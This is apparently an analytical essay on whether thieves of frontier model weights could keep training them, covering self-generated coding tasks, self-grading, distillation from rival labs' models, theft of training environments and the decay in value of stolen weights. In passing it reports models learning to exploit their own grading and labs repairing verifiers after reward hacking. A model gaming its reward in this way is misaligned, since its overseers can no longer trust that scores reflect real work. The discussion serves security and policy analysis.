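This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the same containers with human-written bug reports and existing tests. Training only on bugs saved from an earlier run worked less well than training on fresh ones. When Wei and colleagues just asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, so they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo old changes. The reward for difficulty made hardly any difference.

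Their model had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so some of the gain probably came from untapped ability that any decent training would have brought out. A stolen finished model would have less untapped ability left.

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from a finished 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and got much less from a similar method. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%, about the size of the variation between test runs. Of 63 groups of four repair attempts they examined, 47 contained only failures and 3 only successes, so the model learned nothing from 79% of the groups. The run used only 101 source issues, so a larger run might have done better.

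A stronger model, used as a teacher, solved 17 of the 47 bugs that the first model never repaired, and its reliable solutions became examples for the first model to imitate. With the teacher and a better way of choosing tasks, the first model's score reached 31.7%. But the teacher scored 38.5% on the same benchmark, and someone holding the world's best model would have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

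That holder could instead use more GPU and sandbox time to sample larger groups of attempts. If the model repairs a bug in 5% of attempts, only 19% of groups of four contain both successes and failures, compared with 96% of groups of 64.

Free environments are still useful even if their original tasks are too easy, because a model can write new ones. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a system that does this for a 4-billion-parameter learner, using repositories from SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE. The system writes the description, fix and hidden tests for each task, then keeps the tasks that suit the learner's current ability. Installing the projects was the slow part of building those collections, and a thief could download the installed projects.

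#### When the model has to grade itself

When a coding task is made by planting a bug in working code, the original code provides a working answer and its tests can be used to grade the model's fix. Research or office tasks may have neither a known answer nor tests, so the model has to judge its own attempts.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a mathematical result that the verifier's accuracy limits how far a model can improve itself. It also cites experiments in which a model answered each question several times and treated its most common answer as correct. This method rewards a wrong answer whenever the model gives it most often. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after the model learned to exploit its own grading.

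An independent grader doesn't always prevent a collapse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), models training on their own answers to competition programming problems got better and then worse, even though a separate program ran the tests. Those experiments used small, older Qwen models and a very simple training algorithm, so they are weak evidence about a leading model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims more broadly that current self-improvement "consistently saturates", but some of the evidence it cites dates from 2023.

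Newer models are better at checking their work. *CodeMidas* reports that its coding agents wrote more varied checks as training went on, and that attempts with such checks succeeded more often. Cursor and SpaceXAI had agents build environments for Grok 4.5, but their engineers still specified each problem and decided what counted as a solution.

A thief with a very strong model could therefore probably make plenty of hard coding tasks. The thief would have much more trouble making tasks for work whose quality only an expert can judge, and would still need people to catch the verifiers' mistakes.

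### Borrowing grades and answers from another lab's model

Anyone whose own model is too weak to teach or grade can use another company's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation is about copying a model's outputs and doesn't involve stolen weights.

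Most such copying collects example answers for supervised fine-tuning. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic adds that some of these operations try to generate the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that reinforcement learning needs. Claude would then be supplying the examples, tasks and verifiers that an outside actor would otherwise have to get elsewhere.

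Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, which suggests they had a limited role in grading. Even if each one had graded a complete rollout, they would cover only 15% of the million rollouts in the 1,000-step coding run described earlier. They would be too few to supply every reward, but plenty for testing a lab's own judge or training a cheaper one. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have supplied far more training examples.

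Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these events because it sells access to Claude and supports export controls on chips. It also argues that copying makes Chinese labs' progress look more independent than it is. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in *Fortune*, places it in a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Developers routinely train models on other models' answers. INTELLECT-3, for example, was trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's model.

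This method is most helpful to an actor with a mid-sized or older model. A thief who holds the best model has no stronger one to use, though a different model of similar strength might catch some of its mistakes. Once a lab releases a stronger model, the thief could use it, but would then depend on access that the lab can monitor and cut off.

### Stealing the environments as well

Tasks, tests and container images are files too. They can be more exposed than weights, because outside companies make many of them and keep their own copies.

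Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading labs, suffered a breach in spring 2026. The company confirmed that an attack on the open-source project LiteLLM had affected it, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data. Mercor sells many kinds of training data, so a theft there needn't yield working environments. But the case shows that one break-in at a shared supplier can put several labs' plans at risk, and that a criminal group may choose to sell stolen material rather than train a model with it.

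Which environments are most valuable to steal depends on which model the thief wants to improve. If the stolen model has already trained on a set of tasks, it probably solves most of them, so stealing those tasks along with the weights would add little. They would be much more useful to a lab with a weaker model of its own. To improve the stolen model, a thief would want the tasks the developer was preparing for the next model.

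Verifiers, harnesses and task-building software keep their value longer. If a lab has repaired a verifier after months of reward hacking, a thief without that verifier would have to discover the same flaws through its own failed runs. Some environments won't work outside the lab, however. Cursor's rely on a copy of its production servers, which a thief would have to rebuild or replace.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

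The original developer keeps improving its model after a theft, and the stolen weights don't include those improvements. A thief who took a model with the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would have been 54 points behind the leader nine months later. Lambert estimates that Chinese models, many of them open, are about three to nine months behind the American frontier. If that gap holds, anyone could soon download a model similar to the stolen one.

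Banerjee therefore thinks stolen weights are worth much less when open models are only a few months behind. The delay in getting environments lowers their value further, because a lab that needs six months to build or buy hard tasks may finish just as an open model catches up with its stolen one.

Copying a model's outputs has an advantage over stealing its weights, because the copier can switch to a new model when it is released, while the thief would have to steal the new weights. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's operation, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

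But a stolen model keeps its abilities even as it falls behind the leading model. If it can break into a company's network now, it can still do so a year later, at least where the defences haven't improved. That may be enough for criminals and intelligence agencies. Banerjee also points out that an unreleased model could be very valuable if it greatly speeds up AI research, since even a few months' use might help a lagging country overtake its rivals.

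Further training can slow a stolen model's loss of value. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with a fixed level of pretraining have improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. A thief could hope for a similar rate of improvement only with suitable tasks and enough compute, so environments have the most strategic value to those who want to keep a stolen model competitive for a year or more.

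### What this means for security and policy

A lab should protect its weights first, because a thief can misuse them immediately. To stop a rival from building on stolen weights, it should also protect its unreleased tasks, its hardened verifiers and the software that produces both, including the copies its suppliers hold. A lab that spreads its orders across a dozen small start-ups, as Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic does, has more places to secure.

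In response to the alleged copying, Anthropic proposes better detection of suspicious accounts, stricter access checks, information sharing between companies, and changes that make a model's answers less useful for training. These measures could stop an outside actor from using Claude to write tasks or grade rollouts, but they wouldn't protect a task collection on a contractor's server.

Export controls on chips and weights also don't cover environments. If Surge does sell to Moonshot and Z.ai, they wouldn't stop those sales. A government could restrict environments separately, but it couldn't recall the free collections or prevent a capable lab from building its own. Such a restriction would matter most for expert tasks at the limit of current models' ability, which few companies can make. It would also need a workable definition of an environment, which is hard to write because the same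 container and tests can serve as a training task, a benchmark or an ordinary piece of software.
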